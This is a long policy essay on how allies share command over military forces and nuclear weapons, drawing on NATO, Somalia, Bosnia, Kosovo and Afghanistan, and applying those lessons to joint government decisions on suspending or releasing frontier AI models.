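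Sah and Stiglitz show that members should follow their own tests if each is right at least half the time, but they compared this only with voting the opposite way, not with ignoring the tests. A well-chosen threshold solves much of the problem of governments ignoring their tests. Under the four-of-five rule, a government's vote changes the outcome only when three others approve and one refuses, which together favor approval by a factor of 16. A good result from the government's own tests raises this to 64, and a bad one lowers it to 4. Since approval requires a factor of 37, the government does best to follow its own tests. Governments could also publish their test results before voting, which would make it embarrassing to ignore them.

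Publishing results does not help when governments agree on the facts but want different things. Suppose all five accept that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, but the highest risks they would tolerate are 1%, 5%, 15%, 20% and 30%. If three approvals are enough, the government with the 15% limit decides the outcome, and the model is released. If four are needed, the government with the 5% limit decides, and the model is blocked. The approval threshold then determines whose attitude to risk prevails and no longer corrects errors.

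It also matters who gets a vote. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a vote only among those able to act may favour action, because anyone who thought acting was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to do it. A vote only among countries with frontier developers would have this bias. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt whether a country that will go ahead regardless of the result should have a vote. But it is hard to exclude the United States on these grounds, because the other governments could not enforce most suspensions without it.

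Buchanan and Tullock think that people with different interests can agree on fair rules if they choose them before they know who will benefit. They add that this fails when a dominant group expects to stay dominant. American officials know that most of the models in dispute will come from American companies, so they have little reason to accept one vote in five. They might have more reason if they expected to need other governments' votes against a dangerous Chinese or European model.

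## How do allies share command over forces and weapons?

Military alliances have long included a powerful member that will not let the others outvote it. Even so, the United States has placed American soldiers under a foreign general, and many smaller countries have placed theirs under American generals. Governments can do this because they lend a commander only certain powers for a certain task and keep the rest. They could lend powers over an AI model in much the same way. Command over nuclear weapons is harder to share because nobody can call back a missile, and most allies of the nuclear powers have received only a promise of consultation.

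### Three ways to organise a joint force

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Multinational Operations* (2019), the American forces' manual for working with other countries' troops, describes three basic structures.

In a lead-nation arrangement, one country supplies the commander and most of the headquarters, and the others place their units under its command. The United States led the multinational force in Iraq this way. The lead can also rotate, as it did in 2010, when Singapore, South Korea, Turkey and Pakistan took turns commanding a naval task force against Somali pirates.

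A parallel structure has no overall commander. Each country, or group of countries, commands its own forces, and a coordination centre helps them work together. The Joint Chiefs advise against this if there is any alternative, but sometimes no other structure is politically possible. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States led the non-Arab forces and Saudi Arabia led the Arab ones. The anti-piracy forces also coordinated with Chinese, Russian and Indian warships, which would probably not have accepted an American admiral's command.

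An integrated command has a single commander and a staff from all the member countries. The standard example is NATO, the alliance of 32 North American and European states. According to NATO, its top commander in Europe (SACEUR) runs all its operations and answers to a committee of senior officers. The North Atlantic Council, in which every member government has a seat, is above them both. SACEUR has always been an American, currently General Alexus Grynkewich, who also commands the US forces in Europe. This probably makes the United States more willing to put its troops under NATO.

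### What does a government hand over?

Soldiers in a joint force have two chains of command, one leading to the joint commander and the other to their own capital. The national chain is the stronger. According to the Joint Chiefs, the US president cannot give up national command of American forces and can end their part in an operation at any time. NATO's *AJP-01*, the alliance's basic doctrine, defines several grades of authority, of which these matter most:

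| Authority | What the commander may do | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Full command | Give any order, including on discipline and administration | The soldiers' own country |
| Operational command | Assign missions, move units and regroup them | SACEUR, if the country agrees |
| Operational control | Direct units in a specific mission, usually with limits on function, time or place | A NATO commander |
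| Tactical control | Direct the local movements that a task requires | A commander close to the action |

Operational command gives a commander much more freedom than operational control does. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) explains that operational command lets SACEUR use a unit anywhere in his area. With operational control, he can use it only within the plan that the Council approved, and he normally cannot split it up.

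Countries can put their troops under a foreign general in wartime without giving up full command, as France and the United States did in the Gulf War. In January 1991, France transferred operational control of a division of 10,000 soldiers to an American general, Gary Luck. Luck told the division to capture As Salman, a town 90 miles inside Iraq that had a runway. He also put an American brigade, artillery and engineers under the division's French commander, Bernard Janvier, who later counted 4,200 Americans under his orders. The division crossed into Iraq on 24 February and took the town two days later. Almost all the American units then went back to American commanders.

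Governments use **national caveats** to limit the powers they lend to allied commanders. Some countries limited where their troops in Afghanistan could go and which weapons they could use (Euronews, 2025). Another common caveat requires a country's senior officer to ask the government at home before joining any new operation. One country may let its pilots fire based on a radar reading, while another requires them to see the target first.

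In coalition air campaigns, each country also appoints a "red card holder", an officer who can refuse a strike on the day. This officer works with legal and intelligence experts to check every strike that the headquarters assigns to that country's aircraft. According to Utrecht University's summary of a 2019 article by Jacobsen and Saugmann, the team considers whether it is allowed to hit the target, whether it wants to, and whether it can do so with the weapons it has.

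A red card is weaker than a veto because it withholds only one country's forces. If a Danish officer refuses a strike, Danish jets stay out of it, but the commander can ask the Dutch. The refusal stops the strike only when no other country can do the job. With a hosted AI model, there is usually no other country to ask, because only the developer's home government can make the company switch the model off everywhere. That government's caveat would work as a veto, while any other government's would have little effect outside its own borders.

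### From a council of governments to one pilot

According to NATO, the North Atlantic Council never votes. Its members consult until they reach a decision they can all accept. *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure* (Gallis 2003), a report for the US Congress, distinguishes this from unanimity, which would require every government to say yes.

For written decisions, NATO can use a **silence procedure**. The secretary general or a committee chair circulates a text with a deadline. If no government objects in writing by then, the text takes effect. If one does, the text normally goes back to a committee for more work. In the earlier example of the model Tern, a minister who spent the evening on a flight and didn't object would have counted as agreeing to the suspension.

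Silence suits governments that will accept a decision but don't want to vote for it. Leo Michel, a former Pentagon official, gives the example of Greece in a memo for Sweden's defence research agency, FOI (2024). In 1999, polls showed that 95% of Greeks opposed NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. The Greek government did not break silence by objecting, so the campaign went ahead, and Greece took no part in the combat. NATO doesn't announce who has broken silence, though governments sometimes leak it.

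The silence procedure works less well against several determined opponents. In February 2003, France, Germany and Belgium broke silence to block planning for Turkey's defence against a possible Iraqi attack. The United States then took the matter to the Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat. Germany dropped its objection, Belgium gave way once it was alone, and NATO sent surveillance aircraft and Patriot air-defence missiles. The standoff lasted only days, but it showed members that a veto in one committee may be worth little if the others can take the question to another committee.

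Members can reach consensus very quickly when they agree on the substance. NATO invoked its collective-defence clause for the first time less than 24 hours after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Deciding how to respond was evidently much harder, and the members took until 4 October to agree on eight specific measures to help the United States.

Michel considers two alternatives. The Council could approve an operation and leave the daily decisions to the countries that contribute forces, though some might send a token unit just to take part in those decisions. Or it could approve operations by a weighted majority. He thinks the United States would hardly accept a formula that allowed it to be outvoted, but members would probably never agree to one that ruled this out.

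Once the Council has agreed, authority passes down in steps. In the summer of 2026, for example, Spain sent seven F-18 fighters to Romania after Romania had shot down three Russian drones in its airspace, according to Antena 3's *NATO trimite în România avioane F-18 din Spania*. On paper, an order to such jets would travel as follows:

1. The Council approves an operation and issues an execution directive.
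2. SACEUR works out what forces he needs and asks the members for them. Spain offers its jets and sets conditions on what they may do, where and for how long.
3. When the jets arrive, Spain transfers operational control to SACEUR. It keeps full command, so the pilots remain under Spanish discipline.
4. SACEUR delegates control to his air commander, who passes tactical control to an air operations centre. None of them can pass on more authority than they received, and each can take it back from the level below.
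5. The centre orders two jets to intercept a drone. If a Spanish caveat forbids the task, the Spaniards refuse and the centre looks for other aircraft.

**Pre-delegated authority** is fast because the governments finish their part before any drone appears. They can also give the commander authority in stages. For the 1999 air campaign, they sorted targets into three phases: military sites such as airfields, then bridges and fuel depots, and finally targets such as police headquarters in cities. Gallis reports that the Council had to consent to each new phase but not to each target.

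NATO has recently delegated more authority over air defence. When Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, the alliance took two days to announce a new operation, Eastern Sentry, according to NATO (2025). Depending on the threat, either the pilot or someone as senior as the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) could then decide how to respond to an intruder, a senior admiral told Defense One (2025). Poland said it would shoot down drones with or without NATO's permission. By June 2026, members were preparing to let SACEUR move air defences and set alert levels without formal approval from each capital, DroneXL (2026) reported, citing Politico.

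At their July summit in Ankara, NATO allies moved the authority to open fire over the Baltic states from national capitals to the chain of command under NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe, according to Grosswald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission*. Countries can still attach caveats to the use of their own jets. The change may partly have confirmed existing practice. The Baltic mission had fired only twice in 22 years, both times in the weeks before the summit, and NATO's command had made the decision each time.

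Delegating authority to Grynkewich did not give him many more weapons. Late in 2026, members were still reluctant to put scarce air defences under NATO command, according to Antena 3's *„Suntem cam la limită”. România și Polonia cer ajutor NATO*, which relays another Politico story. Poland asked its allies for F-35 fighters and reconnaissance aircraft after three Russian cruise missiles crashed on its territory. Grynkewich agreed to send one surveillance plane, but the allies did not agree to transfer anything.

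### Keys, vetoes and promises over nuclear weapons

A government can have a say over another country's nuclear weapons in three ways. It can have physical control, meaning the weapons do not work unless its own people take part. It can have a legal veto, meaning the other country has agreed not to use the weapons without the government's consent, but could break that agreement. Or it can have a promise of consultation, in which case it can expect only a conversation.

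Britain had a legal veto over the first atomic bombs. In August 1943, at Quebec, Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt secretly agreed that neither country would use the bomb against a third without the other's consent. Britain gave its consent on 4 July 1945, 12 days before the first test and about a month before the attack on Hiroshima. At a meeting in Washington of the committee that oversaw the joint project, Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson stated that his government agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan, and the minutes recorded his statement.

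Wilson's statement named no city or date, so it was closer to authority delegated in advance than to a decision about a particular attack. Nobody can know what a British refusal would have achieved. The Americans had the bombs and the aircraft, and could have gone ahead without British consent.

The veto did not last long. Leading members of Congress learned of it only in 1947, and some were appalled that a foreign government had a say in how America defended itself. Britain, which badly needed American economic help at the time, gave up the veto in January 1948 in return for some technical information. A secret deal giving London a veto over an American AI model might meet the same reaction.

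Britain and the United States shared physical control of the Thor missiles, 60 American weapons that the Royal Air Force operated at bases in England between 1959 and 1963. Each launch required two keys, an arrangement called **dual key**. A British officer's key started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. The two governments had agreed to make any launch decision jointly, and the keys enforced this. But each country also had nuclear weapons it could use alone, so Britain's power to block a Thor launch could not keep the United States out of a nuclear war.

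NATO has a comparable arrangement today. The United States stores nuclear bombs in Europe, and some allies have aircraft that can carry them. According to a NATO factsheet that Michel quotes, these aircraft can fly a nuclear mission only after the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group approves it and the US president and British prime minister authorise it. Michel notes that if the allies could not reach consensus in time, the United States would still have several ways to strike alone.

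The Multilateral Force would have shared much more. In the early 1960s, the United States proposed a fleet of 25 surface ships carrying 200 nuclear missiles. NATO members would own the fleet jointly, and each ship would have a crew from several countries. A trial with a mixed crew on an American destroyer went well, but the governments never agreed on who could order the missiles fired. If the United States kept a veto, the Europeans would be paying for weapons they could not use without American permission. If it gave up the veto, its allies could start a nuclear war with American missiles, and Congress was very unlikely to allow that. France refused to take part, Britain proposed a different force, and President Lyndon Johnson stopped pressing for the plan at the end of 1964.

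Most allies instead got a promise from the United States and Britain, made at a meeting in Athens in May 1962, to consult NATO's members before using nuclear weapons if time and circumstances permitted. Under the Athens guidelines, the extent of consultation depended on the emergency. The allies expected almost no chance to consult after a Soviet nuclear attack, but they expected to have time after a full-scale conventional attack. In a more limited conflict, the North Atlantic Council was to discuss the matter before anyone used a nuclear weapon. The promise is weak because the government with the weapons also judges whether there is time. The Nuclear Planning Group, which NATO created later in the decade, partly makes up for this by letting allies discuss nuclear policy before any crisis.

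In the Northwood Declaration of July 2025, Britain and France stated that their nuclear forces were independent but could be coordinated, and that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both. A steering group led by the French presidency and the British Cabinet Office directs this coordination. Neither country received a key to the other's weapons or a veto over their use, so the French president and the British prime minister each still decide alone on their own country's weapons.

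### What carries over to AI models?

Lending limited powers would also work well for frontier AI. Country A, where Tern's developer is based, could let a joint official suspend the hosted model for up to 72 hours if criminals were using it to attack payment systems. Country A would keep every other power over the developer and could take this one back. Spain can set the same kinds of limits on its jets, by function, time and place.

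Caveats would also carry over if governments declared them beforehand. A country whose hospitals relied on Tern could require that the hospitals keep access during a suspension, and the early notice would give engineers time to build the exception. Governments could also copy the phases of 1999. The official might be free to close accounts and tighten the safety filters, but need the group's consent to take the whole service offline.

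The silence procedure works well for suspending a hosted model, since a government that missed the deadline could ask for it to be restored the next day. It would be a bad way to approve publishing a model's weights, because a ministry that stayed silent for lack of AI experts or time would have agreed to something nobody could undo.

A sliding scale like the one agreed in Athens would also be useful. It would have required American officials to call a few allies before sending the June letter to Anthropic, since they had time. But the officials themselves would still have decided whether there was time, unless the rule set a minimum, such as one phone call before any order takes effect.

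Three differences limit the comparison. The first is that private companies develop the models. SACEUR commands soldiers whose governments have placed them under his control and who must obey him. A joint AI official would be giving orders to a company, and Country A can lend that official only the powers over the company that its own law provides. In the United States, lawyers still dispute whether the Commerce Department has such power over hosted models. A company can also challenge an order in court, and it employs most of the engineers who know how to carry the order out.

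A red card holder can examine each strike, but no official could examine each of the millions of requests that people send to a model every day. Governments can therefore share decisions only about general rules, such as which groups of customers get access and which kinds of request the filters block. Mistakes also do more harm when a system has many users. When two officers failed to turn their keys, a Thor missile stayed on its launch pad and nobody lost anything that day, whereas switching off Tern would interrupt work in fifty countries.

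Finally, a model runs continuously, so there is no safe default when governments disagree. The Thor keys were safe because a disagreement left the missile unlaunched, which is what both governments wanted on any ordinary day. If stopping Tern takes both keys, one government alone could prolong an attack by withholding its key, and if keeping Tern on takes both, one government alone could end the service.

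A dual key is much better suited to a single, irreversible act such as publishing a model's weights. Two governments could each hold part of the decryption key, so that neither could release the weights alone. But weights are a file that can be copied, unlike a Thor warhead, which was one object in one place. The developer needs a usable copy to run the model, and anyone with such a copy can publish it without either government's part of the key. The governments would therefore also need a law that forbids the developer to publish without their consent, and security good enough to stop anyone else from stealing and publishing the weights.

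## Why do multinational operations fail in the same ways?

A multinational force usually has one commander formally, but the officers under that commander also answer to their own governments. In Somalia, Bosnia, Kosovo and Afghanistan, those governments delayed, changed or refused orders when speed mattered. They had deliberately kept the right to do so, which is probably the main reason the same failures recurred even after they were well known. A joint procedure for frontier AI models would face the same difficulty, since every official in it would also answer to a ministry at home.

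### Somalia: one force and many capitals

On 4 May 1993, the UN took over from an American-led coalition in Somalia, where militias were fighting over a country without a government. The new UN force, UNOSOM II, had about 18,000 people from 19 countries. Officially, its orders went from the Security Council to the Secretary-General, then to his special representative, the retired American admiral Jonathan Howe, and then to the force commander, Lieutenant General Çevik Bir of Turkey.

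In practice, Bir commanded far fewer. His orders reached the soldiers only through their national commanders, and some contingents acted independently, according to *U.N. Peacekeeping* (1993), a report by GAO, the office that audits the US government for Congress. American combat troops were outside his command. *The Effort to Save Somalia*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's official history, says that President Clinton put up to 4,000 American support troops under the UN's operational control but left a Quick Reaction Force under US Central Command.

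The arrangement broke down within five weeks. On 5 June, militiamen loyal to the warlord Mohamed Farah Aidid ambushed and killed 24 Pakistani soldiers. Saudi and Kuwaiti troops did not help the Pakistanis, and The Independent suggested that they either had no time to consult their governments or did not want to go. On 17 June, the force carried out its last major offensive. The Pakistanis and Moroccans then refused to attack again, and the French left Mogadishu on their government's orders.

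Italy openly disagreed with the hunt for Aidid. The Los Angeles Times' *A Red-Faced United Nations Keeps Lid on Somalia Report* says a UN commission of inquiry found that when Bir ordered Italian troops to take a position by force, they negotiated with Aidid's militia to reach it. The UN asked Italy to remove its general, Bruno Loi, but Clough reported that Italy refused. In mid-August, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the Italians redeployed under a compromise reached through talks in Rome, Washington and New York.

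The Italians had reason to complain. On 12 July, the American Quick Reaction Force attacked one of Aidid's command centres and killed elders of his clan. Many of the other contingents had not been consulted and thought the attack was too provocative. The Joint Chiefs' history concludes that the attack hardened Somali attitudes and won Aidid support from other clans.

In August, the United States sent Task Force Ranger, a force of 440 people that hunted Aidid and his aides outside the UN chain of command. They stormed a building in Mogadishu at 3:40 p.m. on 3 October and captured 24 suspects. About 40 minutes later, militiamen shot down one of their helicopters, and then a second, in a battle that killed 18 Americans. Some 90 men were soon trapped around the first wreck, and two small relief columns had to turn back. Bir's American deputy, Major General Thomas Montgomery, had to borrow Pakistani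 tanks and 28 Malaysian armoured personnel carriers from contingents that had taken no part in planning the raid. The larger column left at 11:15 p.m., almost seven hours after the first crash.

The divided command explains only part of that delay. Montgomery had asked Washington for tanks and armoured vehicles on 14 September, but Defense Secretary Les Aspin had not approved them, partly because he expected criticism in Congress. With that armour, the Americans could probably have started the rescue sooner without anyone else's help.

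Clinton soon announced that American troops would leave by 31 March 1994. The commission of inquiry concluded that this left the UN little choice but to give up the hunt. The raid and the withdrawal were both American decisions, yet they determined what the whole force could do. A joint AI body would have the same weakness if its strongest member kept a separate power to switch models off and used it without telling the others.

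### Bosnia: two keys over one town

The UN had peacekeepers on the ground in Bosnia, and NATO had the aircraft. On 9 August 1993, NATO's Council approved a "dual key" arrangement for using the aircraft. The UN Secretary-General had to authorise the first use of air power. Air strikes then needed the consent of both the UN force commander and NATO's commander for southern Europe, according to the United Nations' *Srebrenica Report* (1999).

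The UN and NATO faced very different risks in Bosnia. UN soldiers were scattered across the country in small posts, and Bosnian Serb forces took nearly 400 of them hostage after air strikes in May 1995. The United States, which pressed hardest for bombing, had no ground troops there. Under the dual key, both organisations had to approve a strike, so the more cautious one, almost always the UN, decided whether it went ahead.

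In July 1995, the Bosnian Serb army attacked Srebrenica, which the Security Council had declared a safe area. A few hundred lightly armed Dutch peacekeepers were stationed there. Their commander's requests for air support had to pass through UN headquarters in Tuzla, Sarajevo and Zagreb before any aircraft could attack. His superiors discouraged one request on 6 July and denied another on 8 July. FAMA Collection's *BSA Offensive on the Safe Zone* says that UN officials in Sarajevo and Zagreb believed the attackers wanted only the southern part of the enclave.

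On 10 July he asked again for air support. The UN headquarters in Tuzla and Sarajevo agreed and passed the request to Zagreb, according to the FAMA Collection. General Bernard Janvier, the UN force commander for the former Yugoslavia, put off the decision until the next day. NATO aircraft dropped two bombs on the afternoon of 11 July, when the town was already falling. The Dutch defence minister, Joris Voorhoeve, then asked the UN to stop the attacks because they endangered Dutch soldiers, so a national government, in effect, also had a veto. Over the following days, Bosnian Serb forces murdered more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys.

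Twenty years later, former decision-makers met in The Hague and agreed that the dual key had hampered an effective response (United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, 2015). Voorhoeve told the meeting that air power could have deterred the attacks on the safe areas, but that nobody had applied the threat systematically. They were surely right about the procedure. But the officials who refused the early requests also misjudged what the Serb army intended, and the UN would have made the same mistake if it had held the only key.

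Later that month, Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali gave Janvier his key for air strikes, so civilian UN officials no longer had to approve them. On 28 August, a mortar attack on a Sarajevo market killed about 40 people. Janvier was away, so the British general Rupert Smith gave the UN's approval for air strikes in his place. NATO began bombing early on 30 August, less than two days after the attack.

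The new key holder only partly explains why the response differed from the one at Srebrenica. British peacekeepers had just left Goražde, another exposed enclave, so the Serbs had fewer potential hostages within reach. After Srebrenica, governments had also agreed to respond strongly to another such attack. The officers who turned the keys in August were therefore carrying out a decision that governments had already made, whereas in July officers had been asked to decide for themselves.

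### Kosovo: targets and an airfield

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to force Yugoslav troops out of Kosovo. The Council approved each phase of the campaign, and the Supreme Allied Commander, the American general Wesley Clark, formally had the authority to choose the targets, but member governments examined many sensitive targets one by one. The United States reviewed those most likely to kill civilians, Britain reviewed strikes by aircraft flying from British bases, and France objected to several targets in Belgrade, including bridges.

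RAND's *Operation Allied Force* found that the result was a slow and deliberate campaign, while American officers preferred a fast one with overwhelming force. Other delays arose within the military chain of command. Pilots needed approval from the air operations centre before attacking air-defence radars that appeared only briefly, and a simpler political procedure would not have removed that step. *Friction and Operational Problems*, a chapter on the air war, attributes many lost opportunities to this requirement and to the cumbersome command arrangements.

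Decisions with fewer reviewers could also go wrong. The United States ran some of its most advanced aircraft, including B-2 bombers, under a separate national order. On 7 May, a B-2 bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had confused the embassy's location with that of a Yugoslav arms agency, and several American offices had missed the error. An allied officer who knew the city might have caught it.

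The war ended with a dispute inside NATO's chain of command. On 12 June, about 200 Russian soldiers reached the airfield at Pristina, Kosovo's capital, before NATO did. Clark wanted to block the runways so that Russia could not fly in reinforcements. The British general Mike Jackson, who commanded the troops on the ground, was formally required to obey Clark but refused, telling him that he would not start a third world war. The British government supported Jackson, and the US government did not press Clark's case. Six days later, Russia and the United States agreed on a role for the Russian troops.

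Jackson did in Pristina roughly what Loi had done in Mogadishu. With his own government's support, he rejected an order from a multinational superior. Most people now view his refusal more favorably than Loi's because it avoided a clash between nuclear powers. The right to refuse can't be judged by the delay it causes, since it sometimes stops a dangerous order. This is an argument for letting a government briefly pause a joint decision on AI, provided it gives a reason.

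### Afghanistan: why some governments set stricter limits

From 2003, NATO commanded the international force in Afghanistan. Orders ran from the North Atlantic Council through the Supreme Allied Commander and a headquarters in the Netherlands to a general in Kabul, and then to regional commands. But the general could not freely move troops from a quiet region to a dangerous one, because national caveats, the limits governments set on the use of their own troops, kept many contingents in one part of the country or out of offensive operations.

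This caused a crisis in September 2006, when a Canadian-led force was fighting the Taliban near Kandahar and NATO asked its members for about 2,500 more troops. Several large members with soldiers in calmer regions declined to send them south. At a summit in Riga two months later, some of them agreed to help in emergencies. Canadians continued to die in Kandahar at a much higher rate than most allies elsewhere, and in 2008 Canada's parliament agreed to extend the mission only if another country sent 1,000 soldiers there. Saideman and Auerswald's *Comparing Caveats* notes that the caveats reduced the force's effectiveness and caused resentment within it.

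The two political scientists wanted to know why allies in the same war set such different limits. Their early paper, *NATO at War*, found that the obvious explanations were wrong. They later interviewed more than 250 senior officials for a book. Carleton University's summary of the book, *NATO in Afghanistan*, reports that the limits depended on the form of government. Countries governed by a president or a single party, such as the United States and Britain, set different limits from countries where several parties share power, such as Germany and the Netherlands.

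The reason is that coalition partners have to bargain. A small party that dislikes a mission can threaten to bring down the government, and the larger party may accept caveats to keep its support. Each partner is what Tsebelis calls a veto player. A president or a prime minister with a solid majority has no partner to satisfy, so the caveats depend much more on that leader's own views and can change when a new leader takes office.

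An AI agreement would probably show the same pattern. The Dutch government might need weeks to settle its conditions for suspending a model, but those conditions would then be fairly stable. An American president could accept almost any arrangement quickly and abandon it just as quickly. A joint procedure should therefore collect conditions from governments like the Dutch one long before an emergency, and not rely too much on promises without a legal basis from governments like the American one.

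Elections and cabinets may only partly explain why countries impose caveats. Saideman (2009) also described caveats as a sign of deep differences among NATO countries over the use of force. Those differences would have existed even if every country had the same constitution.

### What do 480 battles show?

Inquiries investigate disasters, so four troubled operations cannot show how often coalitions fail. Measuring that requires a list of battles that includes ordinary ones. *Organizing for performance* (Cappella Zielinski and Grauer, 2020) introduced such a dataset, Belligerents in Battle, which covers 480 major land battles in wars between states from 1900 to 2003. A multinational coalition fought on at least one side in 178 of them (37%).

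Cappella Zielinski and Grauer study single battles because a coalition with enough men and factories can win a war while fighting badly. Some coalitions perform much better than others, and the researchers attribute this to organisation. They argue that a command structure works well if it suits the resources the partners bring and protects each of them from a partner who shirks. By this argument, no structure is best for every coalition, and a group whose members contribute very unequal forces may need a different one from a group of equals.

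*Better Together Or Alone* (Cappella Zielinski, Grauer and Poast, 2018) concluded that non-democracies fight better when they share a battlefield with allies, but that democracies gain much less. This fits the idea that elected leaders put tighter limits on their soldiers. It would also fit the simpler explanation that armies that already fight well alone have less to gain from fighting alongside allies.

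None of these studies can settle how much command structure matters, because coalitions do not choose their structures at random. Suppose 100 coalitions each fight one battle, and command structure has no effect on who wins. Half the coalitions consist of partners who trust each other, and they win 70% of the time. The other half consist of partners who distrust each other, and they win 40% of the time. If 80% of the trusting coalitions and 20% of the distrustful ones choose an integrated command, coalitions with integrated commands will win 64% of their battles and the rest will win 46%.

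| | Integrated command | Separate commands |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusting partners** | 28 wins in 40 battles | 7 wins in 10 battles |
| **Distrustful partners** | 4 wins in 10 battles | 16 wins in 40 battles |
| **All coalitions** | 32 wins in 50 battles (64%) | 23 wins in 50 battles (46%) |

In this example, integrated commands seem to be 18 percentage points better even though they make no difference. A simple comparison can also make them look worse than they are, if coalitions unify mainly when they are losing. In March 1918, for example, France and Britain agreed to a joint commander, Ferdinand Foch, only when a German offensive threatened to drive their armies apart.

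Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing coalitions with similar partners and enemies, or by following one coalition before and after it changes its structure. Even then, something else often changes at the same time, as it did in Bosnia between July and August 1995. In Somalia, the American-led force that preceded UNOSOM II had a much better record, but it also had about 37,000 troops, more than twice as many as UNOSOM II, and a far easier task because its commanders chose not to disarm Mogadishu.

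The battles in the dataset also differ from the four operations. They are large land battles between states, whereas the UN in Somalia fought militias and NATO fought over Kosovo almost entirely from the air. The statistics support the general claim that organisation affects how well allies work together, but they are much weaker evidence about how to organise a committee that has to decide the same day.

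### Testing four explanations

Elected governments answer to voters at home, who may punish a leader if their soldiers die following a foreign general's orders. There is good evidence for this. Casualties and congressional pressure led Clinton to withdraw from Somalia, and research on Afghanistan links caveats to domestic politics. But voters cannot be the whole explanation, because governments of every kind care about controlling their own soldiers. The Saudi contingent in Somalia also seems to have waited for word from its capital, and Saudi Arabia held no national elections.

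A second possibility is that organisations lose track of their past mistakes. Diplomats and officers at NATO's headquarters typically move on after a few years, and Hardt (2017) reports that defence cuts had increased the turnover. The political scientist Heidi Hardt interviewed 120 senior NATO officials, who spoke anonymously, about how the alliance keeps track of its mistakes. They relied mostly on private networks of colleagues and less on the offices that NATO had set up for learning lessons, according to UCI School of Social Sciences (2018).

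Hardt thinks this happens because the official system discourages people from reporting errors. An official who files a report about a failed operation may embarrass a superior or an ally, so it is safer to tell a friend privately. Her book *NATO's Lessons in Crisis* supports this with an experiment as well as the interviews. Private networks preserve candid knowledge, but newcomers may not have access to them, and officials take their knowledge with them when they leave. National reports do not make up for this. Hardt writes in War on the Rocks that most of the officials had never seen another ally's lessons-learned report, and that allies often draw different lessons from the same operation.

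Forgetting does not explain the timing of these failures well, though it surely makes things worse. NATO approved the dual key for Bosnia on 9 August 1993, while UN officials were still negotiating with Italy over its disobedient general in Somalia. That dispute was still in the newspapers, so nobody could have forgotten its lesson. Clark and Jackson had both dealt with Bosnia before they quarrelled at Pristina. They remembered what divided command could do, but each believed he was in the right.

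A more convincing explanation is that organisations recorded their lessons without changing anyone's authority. The UN was slow to publish its Somalia report, and at first let Security Council ambassadors see it only in a secure room. GAO's 1993 report described the broken chain of command but made no recommendations. The United States did change its rules, but the lesson it applied was to keep national control. In May 1994, Clinton signed a directive that set stricter conditions for American participation in UN operations.

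The transfer of the UN key in July 1995 is the best evidence for this explanation. Authority moved to a different person, and the next decision took less than two days. The promise at Riga in 2006 had a weaker effect because each government kept the authority to judge whether an emergency justified sending its troops.

Finally, most coalitions are new. When UNOSOM II took over from an American-led force in May 1993, its headquarters had only 22% of its planned staff. The UN's peacekeeping department in New York had nine military planners for 13 missions. The American-led force had sent a liaison officer with a satellite radio to every large contingent, but UNOSOM II dropped the practice, according to *Somalia Operations*, an American study of lessons from the mission. Contingents then had serious trouble communicating whenever one crossed into another's area. *Practice Makes Perfect for Battlefield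 Coalitions*, a later article by Cappella Zielinski and Grauer, argues that coalitions perform better when their members have worked together before.

Practice would have fixed the radio problems but not the dispute over Aidid, because the Italian and American governments understood each other's positions and disagreed. NATO's members had trained together for half a century by 1999, and they still argued over targets and an airfield. Coalitions are therefore clumsy because they are new, but they are also divided because each government keeps its own authority.

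Exercises and permanent contact points would help governments reach each other on a Friday evening, but they would do little if the government that controls the AI developer disagreed. Only a prior agreement on who may decide, and for how long, would help in that case.

### A committee that worked

The Combined Chiefs of Staff ran the British and American war effort from early 1942 to 1945. The heads of the American armed services sat on it with a permanent British mission in Washington. Field Marshal Sir John Dill led the mission and spoke for the British chiefs, who were based in London. The members argued until they agreed, never took a vote, and left what they could not settle to Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill. The committee had held 200 formal meetings by July 1945.

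Once the chiefs agreed, one commander in each theatre received a single directive for the forces of both countries. Dwight Eisenhower received his orders for the invasion of Europe this way, so he could decide within hours to postpone the landings by a day because of bad weather, without asking London or Washington again.

The Americans and the British took much longer to agree on strategy. The Americans wanted to land in France in 1942 or 1943, while the British preferred to fight in the Mediterranean first. The two countries settled the matter firmly only at the end of 1943, in Tehran, where Joseph Stalin supported the American view. They could argue about strategy for so long because they did not have to repeat the argument in every battle.

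Several things made the committee easier to run than the UN force in Somalia. It had only two member countries, both fighting for vital interests against the same enemies. The British officers lived in Washington and knew their counterparts well, and a joint secretariat kept the records. Nor did the committee depend entirely on one friendship, since its work continued after Dill died in November 1944 and Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson replaced him.

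It also gave no regular seat to other allies with large forces in the war, such as Canada, Australia and France. In January 1945, Eisenhower planned to withdraw from Strasbourg to shorten his line during a German attack. Charles de Gaulle, the French leader, feared reprisals against the city's people and ordered French troops to defend it whatever Eisenhower decided. Eisenhower changed his plan. Even in a coalition this successful, a government without a vote could still take back command of its troops.

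A similar committee for AI, perhaps made up of the United States and one or two allies with strong testing institutes, would probably decide quickly. The governments left out would have to either accept its decisions or do what de Gaulle did, for instance by ordering a local data centre to keep serving a model that the committee wanted shut down.

### Is slow approval worth its price?

Many officers who complained about how NATO ran the Kosovo campaign also accepted the main defence of it, that keeping nineteen democracies together through 78 days of bombing required accepting delays. GAO's *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001) focuses on this trade-off. The need to keep the allies united led to departures from American doctrine that troubled many commanders, yet the campaign achieved its goals with no allied combat deaths.

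Serbian forces drove more than 800,000 people out of Kosovo during the campaign. A faster campaign might have spared some of them, but it might also have split the alliance and ended sooner without an agreement. The United States supplied 700 of the 1,055 aircraft, and many of them flew from Italian airfields. If Italy had withdrawn its permission because it strongly objected to a target, that would have slowed the bombing far more than any target review did.

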